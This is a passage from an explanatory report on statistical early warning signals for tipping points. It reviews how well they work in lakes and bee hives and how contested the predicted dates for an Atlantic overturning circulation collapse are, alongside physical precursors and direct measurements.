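In the cold periods, the climate's response did not change as the next warming approached, so there was no sign of slowing. In the mild periods, only three of the eight measures showed a stronger response in the final third, lasting about two years longer. The coolings may therefore have been partly predictable, though the evidence is modest. Lohmann assumes that the AMOC had collapsed in the cold periods and revived at each warming. If so, the coolings resemble the collapse that people fear today more closely than the warmings do.

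Lohmann also calculated the usual statistics from the same ice. Variance rose before the warmings in all eight measures, even though the direct test found no slower recovery there, so the two do not always occur together in real climate data. Part of the rise may have come from snowfall, which tended to increase during the cold periods, because thicker yearly layers preserve more of the original variation. Before the coolings, snowfall decreased, which would have hidden part of any real rise in variance.

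### The prosecutor's fallacy

Another weakness of tests on past transitions is that researchers choose the records because something dramatic happened in them. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this to the mistake a prosecutor makes in arguing that, because an innocent person would be very unlikely to match the evidence, a defendant who matches is very unlikely to be innocent. The argument fails because, in a city of millions, several innocent people may match.

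Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They held all conditions constant, so the population was never approaching a bifurcation and any collapse was due to chance. They selected 266 runs that had collapsed and calculated trends in variance and autocorrelation just before each collapse. Rising trends were more common in these runs than in the simulations as a whole.

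A population must suffer a rapid string of losses to cross the threshold by chance. Each value in that string resembles the one before and lies further from the average, which raises autocorrelation and variance if the string fills enough of the moving window. The signal is still not a successful prediction, because most populations that start on such a decline recover and a collapse is therefore unlikely at the moment of the warning.

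A method that fitted a specific model of an approaching bifurcation produced none of these false signals in the 266 runs, although Boettiger and Hastings do not claim that it never would. The surest remedy is an experiment with many copies of a system, including those that survive.

### Scoring a warning system

A fair test of early warnings needs both systems that tipped and systems that did not. The true positive rate is the share of tipping systems that received a warning, and the false positive rate is the share of non-tipping systems that did.

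The rates of missed warnings and false alarms both depend on how strong a signal must be to count as a warning. Suppose that ten systems tip and ten do not. A low warning threshold might correctly flag nine of the ten that tip but wrongly flag five of the others. A higher threshold might correctly flag only five and wrongly flag one. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible warning threshold. It runs from the corner where nothing triggers a warning to the corner where everything does.

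The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen tipping system has a stronger signal than a randomly chosen non-tipping one. A perfect indicator scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The AUC does not determine the threshold for issuing a warning, which depends on the relative harms of a missed warning and a false alarm.

### Tests on lakes

Lakes are a good place to look for early warnings because theory suggests that some have two stable states, one clear and one murky. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes an encouraging experiment in which Carpenter and others gradually increased the pressure from fish-eating predators in a Wisconsin lake. Variance and autocorrelation rose as the food web approached its shift. However, the researchers controlled the pressure and knew which change to expect.

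Routine monitoring gave much weaker results. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) studied long plankton records from nine lakes. They first looked for sudden shifts with the features of a true tipping point, such as recovery along a different path. They found four, each in only one of a lake's two plankton groups, although other abrupt changes were common. This gave them 44 records that led up to a tipping point and 242 that did not. For each method, they chose the data preparation that worked best on the tipping records, which gave the method an advantage.

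The best group of methods combined several plankton records and added new data step by step. It classified 59% of cases correctly with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but the uncertainty ranges for both figures included 50%, the score for guessing. The classic moving-window indicators, applied to single records, classified 29% of cases correctly with yearly data.

A high detection rate is not enough if false alarms are also common. With monthly data, one version of EWSNet, the neural network described in the previous section, recognised 92% of the tipping records but raised false alarms for about 80% of the others. A version trained on rescaled data raised false alarms for about 23% of the others but recognised just 12% of the tipping records. EWSNet's developers recommend tuning it to each lake, which O'Brien and colleagues did not do, so they tested it as a general-purpose tool.

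### Tests on honey bee colonies

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) had a cleaner comparison but far fewer cases. The data came from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five became infested with a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed. Beekeepers treated the other five, which survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. Bees keep a healthy hive near 35°C in summer, so temperature is a rough guide to the colony's strength.

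Models of bee colonies do predict slowing before a collapse, and variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives. The trouble was that they often rose in the healthy ones as well. The AUC values were:

| Indicator | Daily averages | 20-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-one autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Noticing that a hive was getting colder worked better than either standard indicator, but still not well. With only ten hives, all these values are uncertain, and 0.66 may not be a real improvement on guessing.

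Simulations suggested that the indicators performed poorly partly because they needed too much data. Even with frequent measurements, they took about 1,600 days to become statistically significant, and one year of data gave no lasting signal, but a mite infestation can destroy a colony in one or two years. The real temperature fluctuations were also strongly correlated, whereas the standard method assumes white noise.

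Neither study tested a climate tipping element. Lakes and hives are in some ways harder cases than the climate, because they have strong seasons and fast-changing pressures. But researchers can observe several lakes or hives and count the errors, whereas there is only one AMOC, and nobody has measured a false positive rate for it on real collapses.

### How likely tipping is after a warning

Rietkerk and colleagues compare early warning signals to a car alarm. If a burglar breaks into a car, the alarm will probably go off. But if an alarm is going off, there is probably no burglar, because passing lorries and thunder also set off alarms and are much more common than burglaries. Similarly, the chance that a system about to tip will show a signal is different from the chance that a system showing a signal is about to tip.

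The second probability depends on how likely tipping was beforehand. Imagine 1,000 systems, of which 100 (10%) will tip within some set period. A fairly good indicator detects 80% of those that will tip and gives false alarms for 20% of those that will not:

| | Will tip | Will not tip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| No warning | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

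Of the 260 systems with a warning, 80 will tip, or 31%. A warning is useful because it triples the estimated probability of tipping from 10%, but more than two-thirds of warnings are false alarms. If there is no warning, the probability falls to about 3%.

This matters a great deal for a plan that holds SAI in reserve until a warning comes. In this example, the false positive rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1% for a warning to be right 90% of the time. A second indicator would help only if its errors were largely independent of the first indicator's errors. Autocorrelation and variance calculated from the same record share much of the same noise and data problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

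A statistically significant trend can even be evidence against tipping. Rietkerk and colleagues illustrated this with their simple AMOC model, starting from a 33% probability of tipping. They supposed that an analyst had observed a Kendall's tau of 0.3, which was significant at the 5% level. In the model, that value was about five times more likely without an approaching tipping point than with one, so the probability of tipping fell to 8.7%. The numbers were only illustrative, but they show why a p-value of 0.05 does not mean a 95% chance of tipping.

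### Detecting lost resilience without predicting collapse

Defenders of these methods can reply that forecasting is too strict a test. A system that recovers more slowly has lost resilience to disturbances, which is worth knowing even if nobody can predict when or whether it will tip. For lakes, O'Brien and colleagues similarly recommend broader measures of stability over the standard indicators, because an unexpected loss of stability should concern managers whether or not a tipping point exists.

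The mathematics of the vanishing valley supports this reply. Chekroun and Lucarini show that the recovery rate in this case is proportional to the square root of the distance to the threshold, while the barrier that a random fluctuation must overcome is proportional to the distance to the power of 3/2. When a quarter of the distance is left, recovery is half as fast as at the start, but the barrier is only an eighth of its original height. A moderate slowing can therefore accompany a large increase in the risk of noise-induced tipping, even while the threshold is some way off.

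A rise in autocorrelation or variance may come from changing noise, changing data or temporary amplification, without any loss of resilience. Researchers would first have to rule these out, for example by measuring recovery directly, as Lohmann did with volcanoes. A well-supported finding of lost resilience would then be a good reason to monitor a system more closely and reduce the pressure on it.

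## Statistical warnings and predicted dates for an Atlantic circulation collapse

Researchers have taken statistical warning further for the AMOC than for any other tipping element, from a finding of falling stability to a predicted date of collapse. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (2014), Boulton, Allison and Lenton tested the standard indicators on a simulated collapse in a full climate model. The indicators gave up to 250 years of warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Continuous measurements of the real AMOC began only in 2004, so claims about its stability rest on fingerprints, which are indirect measures with longer records, such as sea surface temperature.

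### Falling stability in eight fingerprints

The most widely used fingerprint comes from the subpolar gyre, a rotating system of currents south of Greenland. Almost all the ocean surface has warmed, but part of this region has cooled. Many oceanographers attribute this "warming hole" to a weaker AMOC bringing less heat north. Subtracting the global average sea surface temperature from the gyre's temperature should remove general warming and leave the AMOC's contribution.

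Boers (2021), in *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, analysed this fingerprint and seven others. Three of the seven also used temperature, including one that compared the North Atlantic with the South Atlantic, and four used salinity in different parts of the Atlantic. The temperature records began in 1870 and the salinity records in 1900.

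After removing the slow trend from each record, Boers estimated the restoring rate in 70-year sliding windows. In yearly data, a rate of −1 means that a deviation is gone by the next year, and 0 means that all of it remains, so the system no longer recovers. Over the last century, the rate rose almost linearly from near −1 to near 0, and the rise was statistically significant in all eight fingerprints. Boers concluded that the AMOC might have lost almost all of its stability and could be close to its tipping point, but did not predict a date.

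This estimate of the restoring rate includes the correction for persistent weather. To test it, Boers simulated a stable system and made the noise steadily stronger and more persistent. Variance, autocorrelation and the uncorrected restoring rate all gave false alarms, while the corrected rate showed no significant change (p = 0.39). This is a good answer to the objection about noise, but it does not settle whether the fingerprints follow the AMOC closely enough, or whether the AMOC has a tipping point.

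### Extending the trend to a date

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated when the AMOC would tip. They used monthly temperatures from 1870 to 2020 from HadISST, a dataset whose compilers interpolated to fill gaps in the early observations. They subtracted twice the global average from the gyre's temperature, reasoning that the region warms faster than the world as a whole. In 50-year windows, both variance and autocorrelation rose above their natural range from about 1970.

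To turn this rise into a date, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed that the AMOC behaves like the simple system with a vanishing valley, in which the square of the restoring rate falls in a straight line as long as the forcing rises steadily. Their first method has three steps:

1. Estimate the restoring rate in each window from the size of the fluctuations.
2. Square each estimate and plot it against time.
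3. Fit a straight line and extend it until it reaches zero.

In the best fit, the AMOC is stable until 1924, with a restoring rate of about 3.1 per year. The square of that rate, about 9.4, then falls by about 0.07 a year and reaches zero after 133 years, in 2057.

The last window is centered in the mid-1990s, when the fitted restoring rate was still about two-thirds of its original value. The remaining 60 years or so of the line are extrapolation, and the date is sensitive to its slope. If the square of the restoring rate were falling at half the fitted speed, the line would reach zero in 2190.

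Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen prefer maximum likelihood estimation, which fits the whole model to the monthly values at once and finds the parameters, including the tipping date, that make the observed record most probable. This gives a date of 2065. To estimate the uncertainty, they simulated 1,000 records from the fitted model and calculated a new date from each. The resulting 95% confidence interval runs from 2037 to 2109.

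These figures differ from the ones that first drew attention. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's preprint estimated a collapse date of 2057, with an interval of 2034 to 2128, and the article as first published gave an interval of 2025 to 2095. In an *Author Correction* (2025), they reported a coding error that had moved the estimated date by eight years.

The predicted date is when the circulation would cross the threshold, not when a collapse would become visible. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen state that their result depends on the model being approximately correct, and that the collapse might be only partial. They present the result as a reason to cut emissions quickly.

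### The assumption of steady forcing

The straight line requires the forcing to have risen at a constant rate since 1924 and to continue doing so. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen point out that the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, which determines the gas's warming effect, has risen almost linearly during the industrial period.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues reply in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (2024) that this would continue only in an extreme scenario with no climate policy and rapidly growing use of fossil fuels. Factors other than carbon dioxide also influence the AMOC. Aerosol pollution probably held back its weakening in recent decades, and run-off from Greenland has not grown at a steady rate. The total flow of fresh water into the North Atlantic may be the more relevant forcing, but there is no long record of it.

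The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) may have no fixed threshold to which a trend can be extrapolated. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) raised carbon dioxide at different speeds in a climate model. The AMOC remained stable up to 5.5°C of global warming when carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, but collapsed at about 2°C with faster rises. If the real AMOC behaves this way, how close it is to collapse depends on how fast the forcing is changing as well as how much it has already changed.

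### Dates for a system that cannot tip

Ben-Yami and colleagues, who include Boers, tested whether the methods could recognise a system with no tipping point. They generated 10,000 records from a linear system with a downward trend and random disturbances that became more persistent over time. A linear system has only one stable state, so tipping could not occur in any of the records.

The maximum likelihood method gave a finite tipping date every time. Its model always contains a tipping point, so fitting it can only estimate when the system will reach that point. A second method, which extends the trend in autocorrelation, gave the correct result, no date, in only about a quarter of cases.

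The third method extrapolated the restoring rate corrected for changing noise, the indicator Boers introduced. It gave a finite date about half the time, even though the corrected rate showed no notable loss of stability. This happened because random error makes the estimated trend slope slightly up or down, and any trend towards zero eventually reaches it if extended far enough. Testing the trend for significance first would have ruled out most of these dates. The corrected rate can therefore be a reasonable test for lost stability even if it is a poor basis for predicting a date.

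Ben-Yami and colleagues also tested the methods on systems that do tip. When the system matched all the assumptions, maximum likelihood performed best, while the two methods that extend a trend usually predicted tipping too early. Maximum likelihood also gave dates that were too early when the noise became more persistent, and dates that were too late when measurement errors shrank over time, as they have in real ocean records.

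Another test used a model based on Stommel's two vessels. It has the same kind of tipping point as the simple equation but behaves differently further from the threshold. Maximum likelihood again predicted tipping too early. Yet the simple equation fitted these simulated records about as well as it fits the AMOC fingerprint, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's close fit is weak evidence that they chose the right model.

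The simple equation is also doubtful for the AMOC because a restoring rate of 3.1 per year means that a disturbance largely fades within months, whereas in full climate models the AMOC varies most strongly over periods of 5 to 100 years. A slow natural swing could therefore look like a trend towards tipping. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, found that statistical signals before a simulated AMOC collapse depended on which stretch of the record they analysed. Ben-Yami and colleagues note that most 150-year stretches of that simulation did not give an accurate tipping date. The observed fingerprint also covers about 150 years.

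### Different fingerprints and datasets

Ben-Yami and colleagues then applied the maximum likelihood method to real data, using three fingerprints and three temperature datasets. The estimated dates ranged from the 2000s to beyond the year 4700. One dataset, HadCRUT5, comes in 200 versions that represent observational uncertainty. For some fingerprints, almost a quarter of these versions gave no tipping date.

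The choice of dataset matters so much because the method depends on variance, which is sensitive to how the compilers filled gaps in the early observations. The procedure used for HadISST suppresses fluctuations where there are few measurements, so variance rose partly because coverage improved. HadISST was the only dataset in which variance rose throughout the record.

It is also unclear how closely the gyre's temperature follows the AMOC. Winds and other atmospheric changes affect that temperature, and its relationship to the AMOC changes over time. The gyre may have its own tipping point, in which case slower recovery there could be a warning about the gyre and not the whole AMOC.

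These problems matter less for the original finding of lost stability. Ben-Yami and colleagues argue that they affect autocorrelation and the restoring rate much less than they affect a predicted date. *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators of observation-based fingerprints*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, carried the uncertainty in the data through to the indicators. The restoring rate's movement towards zero was still significant, although its size varied widely. The same uncertainty gives tipping dates from 2050 to infinity.

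### Whether the confidence interval is too narrow

In *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026) replaced the equation in the corrected version of the prediction with a slightly more flexible one that can describe either a tipping point or a smooth, reversible decline. The new equation fitted the fingerprint at least as well, and its best fit was a continued weakening with no tipping.

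They then simulated 1,000 records from this smooth decline and applied Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's method to them. The predicted dates clustered around the middle of this century, although none of the simulated systems was going to tip. The method would therefore be expected to produce a mid-century date from a record like the observed one, whether or not a tipping point lies ahead.

The confidence interval is also unreliable. A 95% interval should contain the true date in at least 95% of repeated trials, whatever that date is. Morr and colleagues tested this with simulated records that met all of Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's assumptions and had a known tipping date. The intervals were more reliable when the true date was close to 2065, but they often missed later dates. When the true date was 2174, about 15% of the records gave an interval at least as early as 2037 to 2109. When it was 3924,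 the original code almost never produced an interval that contained it.

Morr and colleagues attribute much of the narrowness to a penalty in the fitting procedure, which discourages low values of the parameter that sets the system's time scale. The table compares results with and without the penalty. The first three rows are Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's estimates, and the others are from Morr and colleagues.

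| Analysis of the HadISST fingerprint | Central date | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected estimate | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Global average subtracted once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Global average subtracted three times | 2068 | 2037–2101 |
| Penalty removed, original code | – | 2042–2834 |
| Penalty removed, improved code | – | 2042–5108 |
| Bayesian estimate with a weaker assumption about the time scale | 2122 | 2055–2512 |
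| More flexible equation | No tipping | – |

The early ends of these ranges all fall within this century, while the late ends differ by 3,000 years. The record therefore does not exclude an early threshold, but it is not good evidence for one, because every range in the table assumes that the AMOC will tip eventually. A government holding SAI in reserve could not use such a range as a trigger, because the early end would justify deployment almost at once and the late end waiting for centuries.

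Morr and colleagues also found mistakes in the fingerprint. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had not adjusted for the different areas of the grid cells, and had included cells covered by sea ice, where the water stays at freezing point regardless of changes in the current. With these errors corrected, the fingerprint no longer passed Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's initial test for raised variance and autocorrelation.

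Subtracting the global average twice is also doubtful. The sea surface in the Pacific at similar latitudes warmed only 1.02 times as fast as the global average, which supports subtracting that average about once. That change alone delays the central date by 58 years, as the table shows.

These criticisms do not show that the AMOC is safe. Morr and colleagues do not dispute that it could tip, or that its stability may already have declined. Boers is also among the critics, which suggests that the disagreement is largely about whether a loss of stability can be used to predict the date of a collapse. The case against doing so is strong.

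### Why climate models do not show the same slowing

If the AMOC has been losing stability, climate models that reproduce the last century and a half might be expected to show it. *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation in historical CMIP6 simulations* (Boers 2026), published in PLOS Climate in October, reports on a search for this in 27 models over the years 1850 to 2014. The models come from CMIP6, the sixth round of an international project in which modelling centres run the same experiments so that others can compare the results. The study calculated three indicators for the strength of the AMOC at two latitudes and for the temperature index based on the subpolar gyre.

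Unlike the observations, none of the models showed slowing recovery in the temperature index. Most models showed no slowing in the AMOC itself, although a few individual runs did. The study's first conclusion is that the simulated AMOC did not lose stability over this period.

The paper's final conclusion is that the observed slowing in the recovery of gyre temperatures is probably a sign of change in the AMOC, and may mean that the real AMOC has lost stability. If some process unrelated to the AMOC could slow this recovery, at least one model should show it, and none did.

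This is a useful test for one kind of false alarm, but it can rule out only processes that the models represent well. It also cannot rule out faults in the observations, because a simulated ocean has a complete temperature record and the real one does not. The earlier analysis of data uncertainty makes it less likely that such faults are the whole explanation, at least for the restoring rate. A bigger problem is that the argument assumes the models correctly reproduce everything else that affects gyre temperatures but get the stability of the AMOC wrong.

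The other reading is that the mismatch mainly reflects deficient models. Boers had already raised this possibility in 2021 after examining 15 models from the previous generation. Six showed a significant loss of stability in the simulated AMOC and three showed one in the temperature index, but none showed both. Boers suspected that the models were too stable, probably because they export too little fresh water from the northern Atlantic. In *Major Atlantic ocean current system might be approaching critical threshold*, a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, Boers also said he was surprised that the fresh water added over the last century could already have had such an effect.

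Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, subjected the AMOC to extreme greenhouse gas and freshwater forcing in 34 climate models. It weakened but never collapsed completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. These winds could make the real AMOC resilient, or the models could share a bias. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point*, a 2025 preprint, argues that the warning signals in models and observations can be made to agree.

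Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, consider the opposite fault, that models may make the AMOC too unstable. They raise this possibility because direct measurements do not yet show a clear decline and some of the models respond too strongly to greenhouse gases and aerosols, but they do not claim that it is probably so. In simulations extended to 2300, every model with the highest emissions lost the deep part of its AMOC, as did at least one model in each of the other emission scenarios. A shallow circulation remained, which partly explains how Baker and colleagues can report that no model collapsed. But it no longer carried heat to the subpolar Atlantic, so the effect on Europe was the same as that of a complete collapse.

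If climate models make the AMOC too stable, the real AMOC could be losing stability that they fail to show. If they make it too unstable, the real AMOC should be less prone to collapse than the simulated one, and the slowing observed in the fingerprints needs another explanation.

Slowing may also be an unreliable sign of an AMOC collapse. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks note that CMIP6 models show no slowing in their historical runs, although the AMOC later shuts down in many of them. They suggest that random fluctuations may cause the tipping, or that the climate may be changing too fast for the signal to develop. The historical runs also end in 2014, long before the shutdowns, so a signal might still appear later. The absence of slowing in a model today therefore does not necessarily mean that its AMOC is safe.

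### What 61 experts agreed on and disputed

In June 2026, 61 experts on oceans, past climates and the mathematics of tipping met to discuss whether the AMOC can collapse, has collapsed before or will collapse. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports the group's conclusions, drawing on notes, recordings and a survey of the participants.

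The participants broadly agreed that statistical early warning signals such as critical slowing down are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world, mainly because researchers can learn too little from them without a deeper physical understanding of the system, and because false positives are a significant concern. According to the report, it is currently unknown whether these methods can provide reliable numbers on the risk of tipping.

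The participants also broadly agreed that the AMOC will weaken as the world warms, though not on how fast, and they did not conclude that it is stable. They considered the record of direct measurements, which covers about 20 years, too short to separate a human-caused decline from natural variation. They also thought the evidence for complete collapses in the distant past was weaker than scientists once believed, which leaves fewer real cases for testing a warning method.

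There were three main disagreements:

- **Past weakening.** The most contentious question was whether the AMOC has already weakened since about 1850. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre*, a preprint from September 2026, takes one side of this dispute.
- **The warming hole.** Participants accepted that sea surface temperatures are related to the AMOC, but disagreed deeply about how, and about whether the relationship stays the same over time. Clouds, aerosols and changes in the winds complicate it.
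- **Tipping.** Most considered it plausible that the circulation has more than one stable state. They disagreed about whether realistic warming could move it from one to another.

The predicted dates depend on all three points. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen use the gyre's temperature as a measure of the AMOC, interpret the temperature's relative decline as a weakening of the AMOC, and use an equation in which tipping is certain if the forcing continues to rise. More sophisticated statistics on the same temperature record would not resolve these disagreements. The 27-model study, published four months after the workshop, addresses part of the concern about false positives, but it also relies on the disputed temperature index.

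The report recommends continuing direct measurements of the circulation, improving physical understanding and combining independent lines of evidence in one statistical framework. It also urges modellers to look for tipping by raising carbon dioxide instead of using the usual method of adding large amounts of fresh water. In a warming world, the main cause of a collapse may be warmer air that prevents the ocean from losing heat, and a warning method that works for collapses caused by fresh water may not work for one caused by warmer air.

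## Physical precursors and direct measurement of the Atlantic circulation

Researchers can work out what would drive an AMOC collapse in particular and measure that, rather than rely on autocorrelation, which works in the same way for an ocean current, a lake or a beehive. The experts at the 2026 workshop wanted more of this physical understanding. Its weakness as a source of warnings is that nobody has observed an AMOC collapse, so the link between a precursor and the collapse has to come from simulations.

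### Salt transport at the southern edge of the Atlantic

Because of the AMOC's salt feedback, one quantity to watch is the net amount of salt the circulation carries into the Atlantic at 34°S, level with the southern tip of Africa. There, the upper branch flows into the Atlantic and the deep branch flows out. If the inflow is saltier than the outflow, the circulation adds salt to the Atlantic, so any weakening leaves the Atlantic fresher, which weakens the circulation further. If the inflow is fresher, a weaker circulation brings in less fresh water, which opposes the weakening.

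Oceanographers measure this effect as a freshwater transport, F. With only two layers of water, it would be:

- F = −q(S_in − S_out)/S₀

Here q is the strength of the circulation, S_in and S_out are the salinities of the incoming and outgoing water, and S₀ is a reference salinity of 35 grams per kilogram. The full calculation adds up the flow at every depth. A negative F means the AMOC imports salt. With a flow of 17 sverdrups and a salinity difference of 0.2, F is about −0.10 sverdrups, which has the same effect on the Atlantic's salinity as removing that much fresh water.

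Van Westen and colleagues tracked F through the simulated collapse they also used to test statistical signals. They held greenhouse gases at pre-industrial levels and added fresh water to the North Atlantic, raising the rate by only 0.03 sverdrups per century. After about 1,750 years, the AMOC fell from 10 sverdrups to 2 within a century.

Before the collapse, F became steadily more negative, reached a minimum and then began to rise. For example, if the flow falls from 17 to 12 and then to 8 sverdrups while the salinity difference grows from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.6, the formula gives F values of −0.10, −0.17 and −0.14. At first the growing salinity difference has the larger effect, and later the shrinking flow does. Beyond the minimum, the AMOC can no longer import enough extra salt to balance the added fresh water. In the simulation, the minimum came 25 years before the tipping point,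 with an uncertainty range of 9 to 41 years.

In the real Atlantic, F is already negative. Van Westen and colleagues also examined five reanalyses, reconstructions that combine observations with a model. On average, F fell by 0.0012 sverdrups a year over the past 40 years, and they conclude that the AMOC is on course to tip. This trend is evidence that the feedback is destabilising and growing stronger, but it does not show how far away the minimum is. Van Westen and colleagues accept that existing records are too short to estimate this distance.

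In the simulation, an attempt to predict the minimum from 100 years of data failed, and consistent estimates required averaging F over at least 35 years. That is longer than the 25-year lead, so forecasters could not wait for the minimum to appear and would have to predict it from a slowing in F's decline. Regular measurements at 34°S began only in 2009.

The meaning of the minimum is also disputed. To keep the ocean's total salt content constant, the experiment removed fresh water from the rest of the ocean surface, making it saltier. About 70% of the fall in F came from the upper 500 metres at 34°S, where this adjustment could have contributed. F might therefore have fallen because of the experiment's design and risen because the AMOC was collapsing, without contributing to the collapse. Van Westen and colleagues reply that the minimum should then have coincided with the collapse, not preceded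 it. Their reply is reasonable but rests on one simulation.

The simulated AMOC also tipped only when the added fresh water reached about 80 times the present melt rate of the Greenland ice sheet. Van Westen and colleagues attribute this high threshold to errors in the model's rainfall, which gave F the wrong sign at the start. They argue that these errors do not affect the warning signal and that the real AMOC may be much closer to tipping.

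### A jump in the Gulf Stream

The Gulf Stream may provide a more visible signal. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, used an ocean model with a 0.1° grid, fine enough to represent the current realistically, and again added fresh water slowly. Near Cape Hatteras, where the Gulf Stream leaves the American coast, it drifted 133 km north over 392 years and then jumped another 219 km in two years. The AMOC began to collapse 25 years after the jump.

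The proposed cause is a weakening of the AMOC's cold return flow, which runs south along the continental slope and passes beneath the Gulf Stream near Cape Hatteras. As this deep current crosses the sloping seabed, it stretches the water column, which changes the water's rotation and helps steer the Gulf Stream away from the coast. In the simulation, the deep current on the slope weakened by about 1.5 sverdrups per century for 360 years, then by up to 10 per century, and the jump followed. Van Westen and Dijkstra suggest that the Gulf Stream may hold its southern path only while the deep flow stays above some minimum, but they have not yet established that minimum.

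In the simulation, water in the top 250 metres at one point off the coast warmed by 6.5°C in two years. The size of the Gulf Stream's shift depends on which years are compared, but on average it was 5.6 times the usual year-to-year variation. The real Gulf Stream varies about as much as the simulated one, so a jump this large would stand out, and satellites could detect it almost at once.

Satellite measurements show that the Gulf Stream gradually drifted north at the same longitude between 1993 and 2024, by 0.16° of latitude per decade, or about 55 km in total. Temperature measurements since 1965 also show a northward shift. In 2022 and 2023 the current was close to the latitude from which the simulated current jumped. However, natural variability in the simulation also produced drifts this fast centuries before the collapse, although the current was further south then. One detailed reanalysis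 reproduces the observed drift without any significant trend in the AMOC.

The 25-year lead is the least secure part of the result. In Live Science's *Early warning indicator hidden within the Gulf Stream could signal the collapse*, Maya Ben-Yami, who led the 2024 critique of predicted tipping dates, says the AMOC will probably weaken faster under real warming than it did in the simulation. The lag could then shrink to "almost nothing", too little for anyone to act on. The jump might also be a response to the AMOC weakening, with no collapse to follow. She would still value a signal that the threshold had just been crossed, but thinks it is not yet clear that the Gulf Stream provides even that. Van Westen also told Live Science that the real lag is unlikely to be 25 years.

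Other models cannot yet resolve the question. Van Westen and Dijkstra say theirs is the only model this detailed in which feedbacks have caused the AMOC to collapse. A similarly detailed model with a changing atmosphere puts the Gulf Stream too far north to be useful. The winds in van Westen and Dijkstra's model repeat every year, so the model cannot show how often a change in the wind might cause a false alarm.

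The two precursors have similar lead times, but this agreement is weak evidence for either estimate because the same group produced both, using versions of the same ocean model and adding only fresh water. MacGilchrist and colleagues consider such experiments insufficient for answering questions about a future collapse. The amount and location of the added water are unrealistic, and a warming atmosphere may weaken the AMOC by a different process.

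### Twenty years of direct measurement

The RAPID array, a line of moored instruments across the Atlantic at 26.5°N, has measured the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) directly and continuously since April 2004. McCarthy, Hug and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise in the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation at 26°N*, found that the AMOC weakened by 1.0 sverdrup per decade up to 2023, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 1.6. Ten-day averages over the same period ranged from −4.3 sverdrups, a brief reversal, to 32.3.

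The trend is statistically significant, so month-to-month noise is unlikely to explain it, but a slow natural swing could. The AMOC weakened strongly in the first eight years of measurements, then strengthened until about 2018 before weakening again. Rahmstorf and Caesar, in *The AMOC is weakening* (2026), note that many indirect indicators show a strong AMOC around 2000 and a weak one near 2010. The measurements may therefore have begun near a natural high. Rahmstorf and Caesar agree that 20 years is too short to separate the human contribution from natural variation.

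McCarthy and colleagues calculated how long it might take to distinguish the decline in flow from the noise. They first removed the direct effect of the wind on surface water, which cut the noise by almost 30%, to 1.8 sverdrups. The loss of flow equalled the noise after about 19 years. If the trend continues, the loss will be twice the noise after 38 years, in about 2042, and three times the noise in about 2061.

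In *Detectability of an AMOC Decline in Current and Projected Climate Changes* (2020), Lobelle, Beaulieu and colleagues estimated how long a record must be to have a 90% chance of revealing a decline. They generated artificial records with trends from 20 climate models under very high emissions. The median required length was 24 years with the models' own variability and 43 years with the much larger variability that RAPID had measured.

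| What the record has to show | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| A typical projected decline, with variability as in models | 24 (range 14–42) |
| A typical projected decline, with variability as measured | 43 (range 29–67) |
| The present trend at twice the noise | about 38 |
| The present trend at three times the noise | about 57 |
| A decline of 5 sverdrups per decade at twice the noise | about 10 |

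A shorter record can still show a significant trend, as RAPID's now does, but that trend is less reliable. Lobelle and colleagues also stress that detecting a decline comes before showing that people caused it.

The last row shows the rate that McCarthy and colleagues associate with a collapse by the middle of this century. They consider the present trend inconsistent with such a collapse, which RAPID would detect fairly quickly. But a collapse can be slower. The simulated AMOC that fell from 10 sverdrups to 2 in a century lost an average of 0.8 per decade, which is slower than the decline RAPID has measured. The rate of weakening alone may therefore not show that a collapse has begun.

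Measurements at other latitudes can help separate a real trend from local noise, which is unlikely to produce the same trend everywhere. Xing, Elipot and colleagues (2026), in *Meridionally consistent decline in the observed western boundary contribution*, applied one method to four mooring arrays between 16.5°N and 42.5°N. The western side's contribution to the deep overturning declined at all four, significantly at three. At 26.5°N it fell by 2.6 sverdrups per decade, but changes on the eastern side offset most of this, so the whole AMOC declined by 0.9 sverdrups per decade.

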